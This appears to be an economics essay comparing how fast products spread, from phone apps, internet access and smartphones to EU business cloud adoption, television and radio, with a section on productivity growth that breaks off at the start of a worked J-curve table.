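Apple opened its App Store on 10 July 2008 with about 500 apps, and people downloaded 10 million apps in the first weekend. The store reached existing iPhones as a software update, so owners did not have to buy anything. Developers could sell apps, take payments and send out new versions without building their own systems to do so. Users had to install each new version themselves until 2013, when Apple added automatic app updates.

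The photo-sharing app Instagram launched only on the iPhone in October 2010 and took about eleven weeks to reach one million users. Nielsen reported that only 28% of American mobile subscribers had a smartphone of any make at the time. When Instagram released an Android version in April 2012, people downloaded it more than a million times within a day. The app was already well known by then, and the new version made it available on millions more phones. Instagram started slowly by the standards of later network products, but it lasted, and it had grown to a billion monthly users by June 2018.

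Pokémon Go, a game in which players walk around outdoors to catch virtual creatures, began far faster. Niantic released it in July 2016, and people downloaded it about 130 million times in its first month. The characters had been famous for twenty years, the game was free, and about seven in ten American adults already had a smartphone. But the measurement firm comScore estimated that daily players in the United States fell from a peak of 28.5 million in mid-July to about 5 million at the end of the year.

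Total downloads never fall, so they can't show a decline of this kind. That requires a separate measure of retention, the share of people who still use a product some time after they start. Niantic reported about 650 million downloads of Pokémon Go in early 2017 and 65 million monthly players that April. This suggests that roughly one download in ten led to current use, though some people will have downloaded the game more than once. Despite the sharp fall after launch, it still had a large audience for a game and went on earning money for years.

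Threads, a social network from Instagram's owner Meta, shows how much a company's existing users can help a new product spread. It opened on 5 July 2023 and had 100 million sign-ups within five days, while ChatGPT had taken about two months to reach that number. People could sign up with their Instagram account and follow the same accounts with a few taps, which removed much of the difficulty of launching a network with no users. Instagram had about two billion monthly users, so the sign-ups equalled about 5% of the people Meta could easily reach.

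Many of Threads' early users soon left. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that daily users on Android phones fell from about 49 million on 7 July to 24 million a week later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that month that fewer than half of those who had signed up were still using the app. Threads then recovered, and Meta reported just under 100 million monthly users in October 2023 and more than 400 million in August 2025. A forecast based on the first five days would have been far too high in the short run, and one based on the following fortnight would have missed the recovery.

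Google+ had a similar start but failed, which shows that an installed base can bring people to a product without giving them a reason to return. Google launched the social network in June 2011 and promoted it through its other services, and it had 10 million users in about two weeks. In 2018 Google said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the consumer version the next year.

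### How the installed base grew

All these products depended on internet access and devices, which took much longer to spread. The table shows shares of American adults, combining Pew Research Center's early surveys with two of its series that run to 2026, from *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) and *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). For years with several smartphone polls, it gives the last one. Pew switched from telephone surveys to other methods in 2023, so small changes around then may not be real.

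| Year | Online | Year | Online | Own a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% | 2010 | 76% | – |
| 1996 | 23% | 2011 | 79% | 35% |
| 1997 | 36% | 2012 | 83% | 45% |
| 1998 | 41% | 2013 | 84% | 58% |
| 2000 | 52% | 2014 | 84% | 59% |
| 2001 | 55% | 2015 | 86% | 69% |
| 2002 | 59% | 2016 | 88% | 77% |
| 2003 | 61% | 2018 | 89% | 77% |
| 2004 | 63% | 2019 | 90% | 81% |
| 2005 | 68% | 2021 | 93% | 85% |
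| 2006 | 71% | 2023 | 95% | 90% |
| 2007 | 74% | 2024 | 96% | 91% |
| 2008 | 74% | 2025 | 96% | 91% |
| 2009 | 76% | 2026 | 97% | 91% |

Internet use rose quickly in the 1990s and then slowed more than a logistic curve would predict. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 97% that passes through the figures for 1995 and 2000 reaches 90% in 2006. The real share was 71% that year and did not reach 90% until 2019, so a forecaster using this curve in 2000 would have predicted 90% thirteen years too early, even knowing the final ceiling.

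The slowdown came partly from differences between groups. In 2000, 70% of adults under 30 were online but only 14% of adults aged 65 or over, and people in households with incomes of at least $75,000 were more than twice as likely to be online as those in households below $30,000. Cost was one obstacle, but many people weren't interested. In 1998, 57% of people who did not use the internet told Pew they did not worry at all about missing out.

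The number of people an online service could reach also depended on connection speed. Only 1% of adults had home broadband in March 2000, when about half used the internet. The share with home broadband passed 50% in 2007 and was 78% in 2026. A video service that needed broadband therefore had far fewer potential users in 2000 than a search engine did.

How long the internet took to reach half of adults depends heavily on the starting date. It took 17 years from a 1983 poll, the earliest in Pew's history of the subject, which implies that about 1.4% of adults were then connecting a home computer to other computers. It took 11 years from Berners-Lee's 1989 proposal, which *The web turns 25* (Shirvell, 2014) treats as the web's birthday. It took seven years from the release of Mosaic and five from Pew's first survey, when one adult in seven was already online.

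How fast smartphones spread also depends on the starting date. IBM began selling the Simon, a mobile phone with a touchscreen and email, in 1994, and Apple released the iPhone in June 2007. In January 2013, Pew found for the first time that half of adults owned a smartphone, more than 18 years after the Simon but five and a half after the iPhone. PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift* says that smartphones took most of a decade to reach 10% of the market, then two and a half years to reach 40%. Quoting only the second figure leaves out the years when smartphones were expensive and awkward to use.

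One way to reduce this problem is to measure the time taken to get from one fixed share to another. The internet took about 11 years to go from 14% of adults in 1995 to 71% in 2006. Entner (2010), in *Smartphones to Overtake Feature Phones in U.S. by 2011*, puts smartphones at 14% of mobile subscribers at the end of 2008, and Pew found that 72% of adults had one in April 2016, a little over seven years later. The comparison is rough because the 2008 figure excludes adults who had no mobile phone, but smartphones do seem to have spread faster than internet access. They had an advantage over home computers because more than three-quarters of adults already owned a mobile phone and paid for a connection by 2008, so many of them could get a smartphone the next time they replaced their phone.

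## How businesses took up cloud services

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power and software over the internet instead of owning the machines that provide them. A business needs only a connection and a payment card to start, so signing up is nearly as easy as installing a phone app. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, but in 2025 only 53% of firms in the European Union (EU) with at least ten employees paid for any cloud service.

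### What the cloud replaced

A firm that wanted a new computer system in 2000 usually bought servers, put them in a cool, secure room and hired people to run them. It also had to decide in advance how many servers to buy. A shop that needed 50 servers in December and ten in every other month had to own 50, or risk its website failing at Christmas.

Amazon offered an alternative in 2006. In March it opened Simple Storage Service (S3), which stored files for 15 cents per gigabyte per month. In August it opened Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) to a limited number of customers, who could rent virtual servers, each a share of a physical machine, for ten cents an hour. A hundred servers for ten hours cost $100, the same as one server for a thousand hours. The shop in the example would pay for an average of about 13 servers over the year. DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*,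 describe this as a change from a sunk investment, which a firm cannot easily recover, to a cost that largely varies with use.

Rented software is older than rented servers. Salesforce began selling customer-management software through the web browser in 1999. Amazon's server rental service, EC2, was unfinished when it opened. A virtual server lost its files when it shut down, and Amazon didn't add permanent disks or a reliability guarantee until 2008, so some of the early hesitation was a reasonable response to these limits.

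### The adoption record

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they pay for cloud services. The share that paid rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*. The table adds Eurostat figures for the years in between, taken from Stackscale's *Cloud adoption among EU enterprises in 2023*, and the latest figures by firm size, taken from Thiopoulou's *Half of the Businesses in Cyprus Use Cloud Computing* (2026).

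| Year | All firms | 10–49 employees | 50–249 employees | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18% | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 24% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 36% | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 41% | 38% | 53% | 72% |
| 2023 | 45% | 42% | 59% | 78% |
| 2025 | 53% | 49% | 67% | 85% |

Large firms were already ahead in cloud use in 2014. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, almost 40% of large firms used the cloud that year, compared with 27% of medium-sized firms and 20% of small ones (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2016). Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by one out of every five enterprises* (2014) reports that 97% of firms had internet access and 19% used the cloud. The 19% is slightly higher than the figure in the table because it includes the United Kingdom.

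Adoption seems to have levelled off well below 100% in the leading countries. In Sweden it was 75% in 2021 and 72% in both 2023 and 2025. Adoption may level off at a much lower rate among very small firms. Among Swedish firms with fewer than ten employees, it rose only from 28% in 2017 to 32% in 2025, according to DBnomics' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise*.

The US Census Bureau asked firms of every size about their cloud use in 2017. About 54% bought at least one cloud service, according to *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* (2022), a working paper from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The estimate rises to 78% when researchers fill in missing and "don't know" answers, which were common at large firms. The American and European surveys asked different questions, so these figures do not show how far ahead the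 United States was. In the working paper's comparison, American firms with 10 to 49 employees were roughly level with those in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and behind those in the Nordic countries.

### Email first, core systems later

Both surveys count a firm as a user if it pays for a single cloud service, often email. Among EU firms that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85% used them for email and 72% for office software, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Only 30% (about 16% of all firms) rented enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps a firm's orders, stock and accounts in one system, and 28% rented computing power to run their own programs. Renting computing power is the use closest to EC2, and about 15% of all firms were doing it nineteen years after EC2 opened.

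Many more firms have ERP software than rent it as a cloud service. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that 41% of small firms and 89% of large ones have ERP software of any kind. If at least 41% of all firms have it and 16% rent it, at most about four in ten ERP users rent it. Some of the others may run their own copy on rented servers.

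The gap between simple and complex uses is even wider in some industries. In 2025, 69.5% of Irish construction firms had cloud email, but only 6.1% had cloud software for managing customers, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

Businesses had taken up the internet in a similar order. Agrawal and colleagues revisit a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. It found that workplaces in big cities were more likely to use advanced systems such as ERP, but slightly less likely to use email and web browsing. Email needs little expertise and is most useful to a firm far from its customers and suppliers. An ERP system needs new ways of working, which are easier to work out where specialists live nearby.

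### Why an established firm takes years

A wholesaler with 300 employees might run its orders and accounts on its own servers. Before moving to the cloud, it has to find out which programs it runs. Programs that staff wrote over twenty years may exchange data in ways nobody has documented, so moving one can break another. For each program, the firm must decide whether to copy it to rented servers, rewrite it, replace it with a rented product or leave it alone. Copying is usually quickest, but a program designed for one permanent machine gains little from the option to add servers by the hour. The Taftville mill likewise gained little from using an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

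Then the firm has to move its data. Uploading ten terabytes at ten megabits a second takes about 93 days, and new orders keep arriving in the meantime. Staff have to remove duplicate records and convert the rest to the new format. They often run the old and new systems side by side until the results agree.

Lawyers and security staff also have to approve the plan. They need to know where the supplier will keep the data, which country's courts can demand it and who pays if someone steals it. In 2014, 42% of EU firms that did not use the cloud told Eurostat that they knew too little about it, and 37% named the risk of a security breach. Saran (2014) reports that, among firms already using the cloud, the risk of a breach limited further use at 57% of large firms and 38% of small and medium-sized ones. Large firms were still more likely to use the cloud, so the worry probably delayed or narrowed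 their use more often than it prevented it.

American firms reported fewer obstacles in 2018. In the Census Bureau's survey, 54% said nothing had kept them from using the cloud, and 30% said it was not relevant to their business. Only 7% named cost and 4% security. Concern may have faded by then, but the survey also included many tiny firms with little to move to the cloud, which could also explain the low figures.

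A firm that already owns servers can save money by waiting to move to the cloud. Suppose the wholesaler's servers cost $50,000, last five years and cost $6,000 a year to run, while renting would cost $12,000 a year. Renting is cheaper than buying and running new servers, which would cost $16,000 a year, but twice as expensive as running the servers the firm has already paid for. The owner therefore has good reason to wait until they wear out, like a factory owner with a working steam engine. If every firm replaces its servers every five years, only about a fifth of firms face this decision each year. Long contracts also delay the move, and the European Parliamentary Research Service gives them as a possible reason why public bodies lagged behind private firms.

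Staff also need new skills. Administrators who used to maintain machines have to learn to configure rented ones securely and to switch off those nobody is using. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on electronic medical records, which also require hospitals to change how they work. Savings took several years to appear, and hospitals with few health-technology workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption.

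Even a company with excellent engineers can take years to move to the cloud. In August 2008, Netflix decided to leave its own data centres after a database failure stopped it posting DVDs for three days. It rebuilt nearly all its systems instead of copying them across, and finished in January 2016.

These steps help explain why few firms rent their core systems, but they are a weaker explanation for why only 53% use the cloud at all. Eurostat counts a firm as a cloud user once it pays for a simple service such as email, so a firm halfway through a long migration is already part of the 53%. The other 47% had not bought any such service, presumably in some cases because their existing email worked well enough or they saw no use for the cloud.

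### Which firms gained

Firms that choose the cloud may already be growing faster than others, so simply comparing users with non-users cannot isolate the cloud's effect. To get around this, DeStefano and colleagues used the spread of fibre broadband in Britain between 2009 and 2014. Fibre made cloud services more practical by speeding up uploads, but its speed fell with distance from the local telephone exchange. Some exchange sites dated from the nineteenth century. Firms close to an upgraded exchange therefore became more likely to use the cloud for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

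The researchers used data on 8,251 firms from 2008, 2013 and 2015, and classed those aged ten or under in 2008 as young. They estimate that adopting cloud services raised employment at young firms by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year. Older firms had no significant growth in either, and a smaller gain in sales per worker. The older firms reorganised, closing some sites and opening fewer new ones. Their investment in IT equipment and software per employee was 48% lower after adoption, while young firms' investment did not change significantly.

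The estimate for young firms is very large, since an extra 14.3% a year for seven years makes a firm about two and a half times as big as it would otherwise have been. The average young firm, though, had fewer than 20 employees. The result applies to firms that adopted the cloud because of fibre, which may have had the most to gain. Fibre could also have helped them in other ways, but the researchers found little connection between fibre and the other digital technologies they checked. They also found no sign that firms in upgraded areas had been growing faster before the upgrade.

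Young firms gained more from the cloud than older firms did, but they were not quicker to adopt it. Across the sample, 17% of young firms used it, compared with 24% of older ones. The study excludes firms founded after 2008, so it does not cover businesses that used the cloud from the start.

*Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* describes two American studies that also suggest an advantage for new firms. Jin and McElheran (2017) studied manufacturers, using spending on IT services as a rough measure of cloud use. This spending reduced young firms' annual failure rate by about 5%, while traditional IT investment raised it by about the same amount. For older firms, both kinds of spending reduced the failure rate. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that investors in online start-ups backed more companies with less money each, and abandoned the failures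 sooner, because the cloud let founders test ideas without first buying servers.

ITIF's *Adoption of Advanced Technologies Associated With Higher Labor Productivity in 2016–2018* (2022) summarises a study of about 300,000 American firms. Those that had adopted at least one of five technologies had 11.4% higher labour productivity. The five include robots and AI as well as the cloud, so the figure does not isolate the cloud's effect. The difference may also arise because more productive firms adopt more technology.

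### The cloud as a software precedent

Suppliers delivered cloud services over existing connections, and customers could start within minutes. A forecaster who chooses software precedents for those features has to include the cloud, which makes the speed of adoption vary much more within the group. Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in under four years, but cloud use among EU firms has grown more slowly. A logistic curve through the 2014 and 2025 figures takes about 25 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if that ceiling is 80% of firms, and nearly 30 years if it is 100%.

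The same calculation for electric motors in American factories, using the figures for 1909 and 1929 and a ceiling of 100%, gives about 37 years. The comparison is rough because the motor figures measure shares of power and the cloud figures count firms. Still, the cloud's spread among established firms looks more like the factory motor's than a popular app's. Someone who installs an app seldom has to dismantle an older system first or get colleagues to agree.

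Firms could sign up for cloud services with a payment card, but not all of them could use the services well right away. The British evidence shows that faster uploads made firms more likely to adopt, so some were waiting for better broadband as well as for their own managers to act. Slow broadband would be less of a delay for an AI service that sends short pieces of text.

Counting the firms that buy cloud services also leaves out people who use them indirectly. Instagram moved to Amazon's EC2 servers soon after its launch in 2010, so its first million users relied on EC2 without buying cloud services themselves. Established firms can therefore be slow to adopt a capability that new firms already use to reach the public.

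## Whether software or a later date explains faster adoption

Cloud services spread slowly among established firms, so being software is not enough to make a product spread fast. The software that did spread fast also had the advantage of arriving later. Chrome arrived when most American adults were already online, whereas Edison's lamp arrived when almost no home had electricity. Comparing the two therefore cannot separate the effect of being software from the effect of the date.

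A later date tends to speed adoption indirectly, because households have higher incomes and power lines, roads and phone networks already exist. Products also spread faster when their price is low and when buyers can benefit without coordinating with anyone, and these advantages depend less on the date. A telephone, unlike a radio, is useless until somebody else has one. Software often has all these advantages, but some physical products do too.

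### Two centuries of adoption lags

If software were the main reason for faster adoption, the speed-up should have begun when software became common. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data on 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. For each country, they estimated the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in that country.

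Records of that first year are often missing, so the economists inferred it from the shape of later data. In their model, use grows very quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly afterwards. Leaving out the terms for national income, the logarithm of use in year t is

m(t) = a + bt + c ln(t − T),

where T is the year of adoption and a, b and c are constants. Use therefore grows at the rate b + c/(t − T). Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and assumed they were the same everywhere, so a country with faster growth in a given year must have adopted more recently. For steam and motor merchant ships, this gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

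The average adoption lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010, the average is 45. The average lag fell by 4.3 years with each decade that passed before a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before software could have caused it.

The method dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention in 394 of 1,278 cases, and the economists discarded those results. The data also make adoption of recent inventions look faster than it was. Each country needed more than ten yearly observations, and the data ended in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag much longer than ten years, and countries that adopted it later were excluded. This matters much less for nineteenth-century technologies, which also fit the trend.

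*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this line of work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Its estimates make it possible to compare physical and digital technologies from the same period.

| Technology | Starting year | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
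| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Oxygen steelmaking has the same average lag as the personal computer, although the estimates cover only 35 countries for steel and 63 for computers. 4G, a network of physical equipment, has the shortest lag. Phone companies could put much of that equipment on masts they already had.

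However, Fink and colleagues count 3G and 4G from their first public service, but electric cars from a General Motors prototype and solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, which makes the mobile networks look faster. The data on electric cars also begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, so the average lag of 37 years may partly reflect when the records start.

### Early arrival and heavy use

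These lags measure when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before most of its people do. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) separately estimated the date of arrival and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, the lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened.

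Fink and colleagues estimate that electricity took an average of 49 years to reach countries, while the internet took six. But the gap in use was about as large for the internet, with an average intensity of use about 44% of that in advanced economies, compared with about 46% for electricity.

The 4G data measure access rather than use, because they include everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even people who have no phone. Developing countries score 35% above advanced economies on this measure, which makes mobile networks seem like an exception.

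Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the data include how heavily adopters use them. The amount each person uses has no ceiling, unlike the share of people who use a technology, which cannot exceed 100%.

### Faster adoption of household goods

American household data also show adoption speeding up. Epoch AI fitted trends to Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig's chart of household technologies. On the fitted line, the time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years for technologies from 1900 to about 17 years for those from 2000.

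The time to reach 10% adoption did not clearly fall. If it was eight years at both dates, the time from 10% to 70% would have fallen from 32 years to nine. Later products may therefore have taken just as long to become good and cheap enough for their first buyers, and then spread much faster to everyone else.

Most products in this chart are consumer electronics. Epoch AI kept only those that reached 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, which excluded the internet because it had not reached all four levels when the data ended in 2005. The speed-up is therefore mainly among physical goods.

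Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, tried to explain why later products spread faster, using 31 electrical household products sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. The estimated time for a product to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual maximum adoption fell from 13.8 years for one that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980. Purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale accounted for almost all the variation in speed, leaving no separate trend over time.

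This supports the view that date is a proxy for other conditions. It is weaker evidence that purchasing power in particular sped up adoption, because purchasing power rose fairly steadily over the period, as did many other things that could have had the same effect.

Van den Bulte found that products requiring large investments in infrastructure, such as radio, television and mobile phones, spread faster than others after reaching 5% of households. This seems to contradict the idea that a need for infrastructure slows adoption. But somebody had already built the first stations or masts before products reached 5%, so the measure leaves out much of the wait for infrastructure. Companies may also have built expensive networks only for products they expected to be popular.

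### Television and the internet

Television allows a direct test because the US Census Bureau published both the share of households that had a television and the share that used the internet at home. The television figures below are for January of each year and come from the bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). The internet figures up to 2009 come from its *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), and the last two come from File's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2013). The bureau did not ask about the internet every year.

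| Year | Homes with television | Year | Homes using the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 9.0% | 1997 | 18.0% |
| 1951 | 23.5% | 2000 | 41.5% |
| 1952 | 34.2% | 2001 | 50.4% |
| 1953 | 44.7% | 2003 | 54.7% |
| 1954 | 55.7% | 2007 | 61.7% |
| 1955 | 64.5% | 2009 | 68.7% |
| 1956 | 71.8% | 2010 | 71.1% |
| 1957 | 78.6% | 2011 | 71.7% |

Television went from 18% to 71% of homes in a little over five years, by interpolation between the January figures, while home internet use took thirteen. Television did this even though regulators authorised no new stations between September 1948 and July 1952, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets*.

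A television set cost a typical worker several weeks' pay, but most homes already had electricity, advertisers paid for the programmes, and the whole family could use one set from the first evening. Home internet required a computer, a monthly subscription and some skill, and in the 1990s there was less to do online.

Television spread faster than home internet access, so the internet's growth can't be used as evidence that digital technologies spread unusually fast. But this doesn't mean that physical products generally spread faster than software, because home internet access is itself a physical connection.

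Radio had also spread quickly a generation earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* lists 60,000 homes with a radio in 1922 and 2.75 million in 1925, about one home in ten. The share was 39% in 1930 and 73% in 1940, according to *Selected Communications Media*.

Radio kept spreading during the Depression, while home telephone use declined. Between 1929 and 1933, the share of homes with a telephone fell from 41.6% to 31.3%, while the number with a radio rose from about 10 million to 19 million. Incomes fell for buyers of both. The most likely reason for the difference is that a telephone came with a monthly bill, which a family could stop paying, whereas a radio cost little to use once the family owned it.

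The same product can spread at very different speeds in different places. The Museum of Broadcast Communications reports that 63% of homes in New Jersey had a radio in 1930, compared with 5% in Mississippi. *Radio Use in Germany*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that 19% of German households had one in 1930 and 62.7% in 1940, when Germany was still behind the United States.

Home internet use varied almost as widely by education. File reports that 75% of American households headed by a college graduate used the internet at home in 2001, but even in 2011 only 37% of those headed by someone who had not finished high school did.

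### Start dates, households and survivors

Whether television spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date. Philo Farnsworth transmitted an electronic television picture in 1927, and television reached 70% of American homes in 1955, 28 years later. The internet took 27 years from 1983, the date Fink and colleagues use, so the two took almost equally long when counted from invention.

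But the Census Bureau notes that research and development on consumer electronics stopped during the Second World War. At the end of 1946, only 0.1% of homes had a television, according to the Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations*. Television reached 70% of homes nine years later. Home internet took 17 years to reach the same share, counting from the release of the Mosaic browser in 1993. These later starting dates are more relevant to a forecast about a product that already works.

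It also matters whether a survey counts people or households. Suppose every home has two adults and each adopts a product independently with probability p. The share of homes with at least one user is then

1 − (1 − p)²,

so if half of adults use the product, three-quarters of homes have a user. In practice adults in the same home often adopt together, which narrows the gap. beSpacific's *Internet Use Triples in Decade, Census Bureau Reports* quotes figures of 62% of households and 64% of adults for 2007, but the household figure counts only use at home, while the adult figure counts use anywhere.

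Such differences can shift a milestone by years. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults online passed 70% in 2006, four years before home internet use passed that level in the Census data. Counting devices instead of homes causes a similar problem. The Early Television Museum lists televisions in 52.9% of homes at the end of 1952, but the Census table lists 44.7% for January 1953. The museum's percentages match the number of sets divided by the number of homes, so a family's second set would count as another home.

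The bias towards successful products affects formal datasets as well as lists drawn from memory. Cable television grew from 2.3% of American homes with a television in 1965 to 68.0% in 2000, and stayed there in 2001. A rule that keeps only technologies above 70% would exclude it. Fink and colleagues' data also include only technologies that became widely used, so their averages don't measure how often new technologies fail to spread.

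Including only products that reached 70% of homes can also make adoption appear to speed up. Suppose companies launched two products in 1985, and one took 15 years to reach 70% of homes and the other took 30. In data ending in 2005, only the first would qualify, so the average would be 15 years. If both had launched in 1905, both would qualify and the average would be 22.5 years. Epoch AI acknowledges that its 70% rule introduces a selection bias but says the bias does not substantially change its conclusions.

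### Better predictors than the label

The most useful thing to know when judging how fast a product will spread is whether its buyers already have everything else it needs. Buyers of televisions and mobile apps did, but buyers of electric lights did not.

Adoption speed also depends on who has to agree and what they have to change. A family could buy a television without asking anyone and enjoy it that evening, but a firm that moves its accounts to the cloud has to get approval and retrain staff first. Television spread faster than cloud services more because of this difference than because one is a machine and the other is software.

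The effect of price on adoption is harder to judge because people respond to more than the purchase price. The telephone's decline in the Depression suggests that recurring bills can matter as much as the initial cost, and the adoption of televisions shows that households will pay a lot for something they value immediately.

Software is cheap to copy, which gives it an advantage, but this does little to reduce delays when buyers lack suitable devices, cannot decide alone or have to reorganise their work.

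These predictors come partly from cases whose outcomes are already known, so they could fit the past better than the future. Van den Bulte's study is stronger evidence because it compares many products, but it covers only household goods. No comparable dataset rates business technologies by how much reorganisation they require, which probably affects how fast they spread more than any other feature.

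## What the internet, cloud and smartphones did to the economy

Americans quickly took up the internet in the late 1990s and smartphones after 2007. Labour productivity, the value produced per hour of work, grew unusually fast in the first period and unusually slowly in the second. A product's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to economic output, or how soon.

### Productivity growth since 1947

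Economists usually divide U.S. productivity growth since the Second World War into four periods. The growth rates below cover businesses outside farming and come from *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | New computing technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | Mainframes |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | Personal computers |
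| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | Web browsers, search engines |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | Smartphones, cloud services |

Growth averaged only 0.8% a year from 2010 to 2018, while the share of adults with smartphones rose from a minority to more than three-quarters. Growth has been around 2% a year since the end of 2019. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) describes the computer age as the only burst of fast growth since the 1970s.

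Ten years of growth at 2.8% rather than 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher in 2004 than it would otherwise have been, and the economy kept that gain after the surge ended.

The timing of the slowdown doesn't prove that smartphones and cloud services did little, because growth might have been even lower without them. The slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis, but weak investment after the crisis probably prolonged it.

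### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for three decades, but productivity growth had fallen by almost half. Economists call this Solow's paradox.

Part of the answer is that firms still owned few computers relative to everything else. Economists estimate the effect with growth accounting, which splits productivity growth into parts. Leaving out some refinements, the version in Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, is

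growth in output per hour = Σ aⱼkⱼ + a_L q + m.

Here kⱼ is the growth of one type of capital, such as computers, per hour worked, and aⱼ is the share of national income that this capital earns. The term q is the growth in workers' skills, and a_L is labour's share of income. The term m is the growth of total factor productivity, which is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the early 1990s, computers made up about 2% of the equipment and buildings American businesses owned, so computing power could grow very fast without adding much to economic growth. If computers earn 1% of national income and computing power per hour worked grows by 20% a year, computers add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

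### Making computers and using them

Information technology (IT) enters this equation in two places. A shop that buys computers to track its stock has more capital per worker, which raises the first term. A chip factory that produces better chips with the same staff and machines raises m by an amount proportional to the factory's sales divided by the economy's output.

The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel broke down the surge in productivity growth in figures published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2001). Productivity grew 1.04 percentage points a year faster in 1996–1999 than in 1991–1995. The use of more IT equipment contributed 0.45 points, greater efficiency in making it 0.37, and greater efficiency in the rest of the economy 0.30. Other factors subtracted 0.10.

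IT accounted for almost four-fifths of the acceleration, but nearly half of that contribution came from the firms that produced the technology. This makes the surge an imperfect precedent for software, because a new program that runs on existing machines can make its users more productive but does not create a boom in computer manufacturing. The web was also too new in 1996 to explain much of the gain, which came more from computers and networks that firms had been buying for years.

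Wholesalers and retailers were among the main users to benefit. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that virtually all the growth in American retail productivity in the 1990s came from more productive new stores replacing weaker ones that closed.

After 2000 the dot-com boom collapsed and firms cut their spending on IT, but productivity growth rose further for several years. Oliner and colleagues found that making and using IT both contributed less to this growth than before. Industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterwards, which suggests that managers were cutting costs under pressure. Firms can't repeat such savings every year, but Oliner and colleagues' central forecast in 2007 was still for productivity growth of 2.25% a year, with a range of 1.25% to 3.25%. Actual growth over the next several years was near the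 bottom of that range.

From 2004 to 2012, IT added about as much to growth as it had between the mid-1970s and 1995. The official price index for IT equipment and software fell by about 6% a year during the boom, but by only about 1% a year in this later period. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, suggest that firms had already made the easiest improvements. Distributors had reorganised to hold less stock, waste less and employ fewer people, which they could do only once.

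### The productivity J-curve

Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American firms in which the gains from IT took several years to appear, because managers first had to develop new processes. This work also distorts growth accounting, which includes what firms spend on computers and software but misses much of what they spend on learning to use them.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why measured productivity first dips and then climbs, like the letter J, when firms reorganize their work. When employees spend a month redesigning how a firm handles orders, statisticians count their hours as an input but don't count the new process as an output, even though it is an asset that will be useful for years. Measured productivity is therefore too low. Later the process helps the firm produce more, but because statisticians never recorded it as capital,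 the extra output looks like a gain in efficiency that required no investment.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to spend two years redesigning how the firm works. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new process raises everyone's output by 20%.

| Year | Staff on redesign | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including the redesign |
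|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
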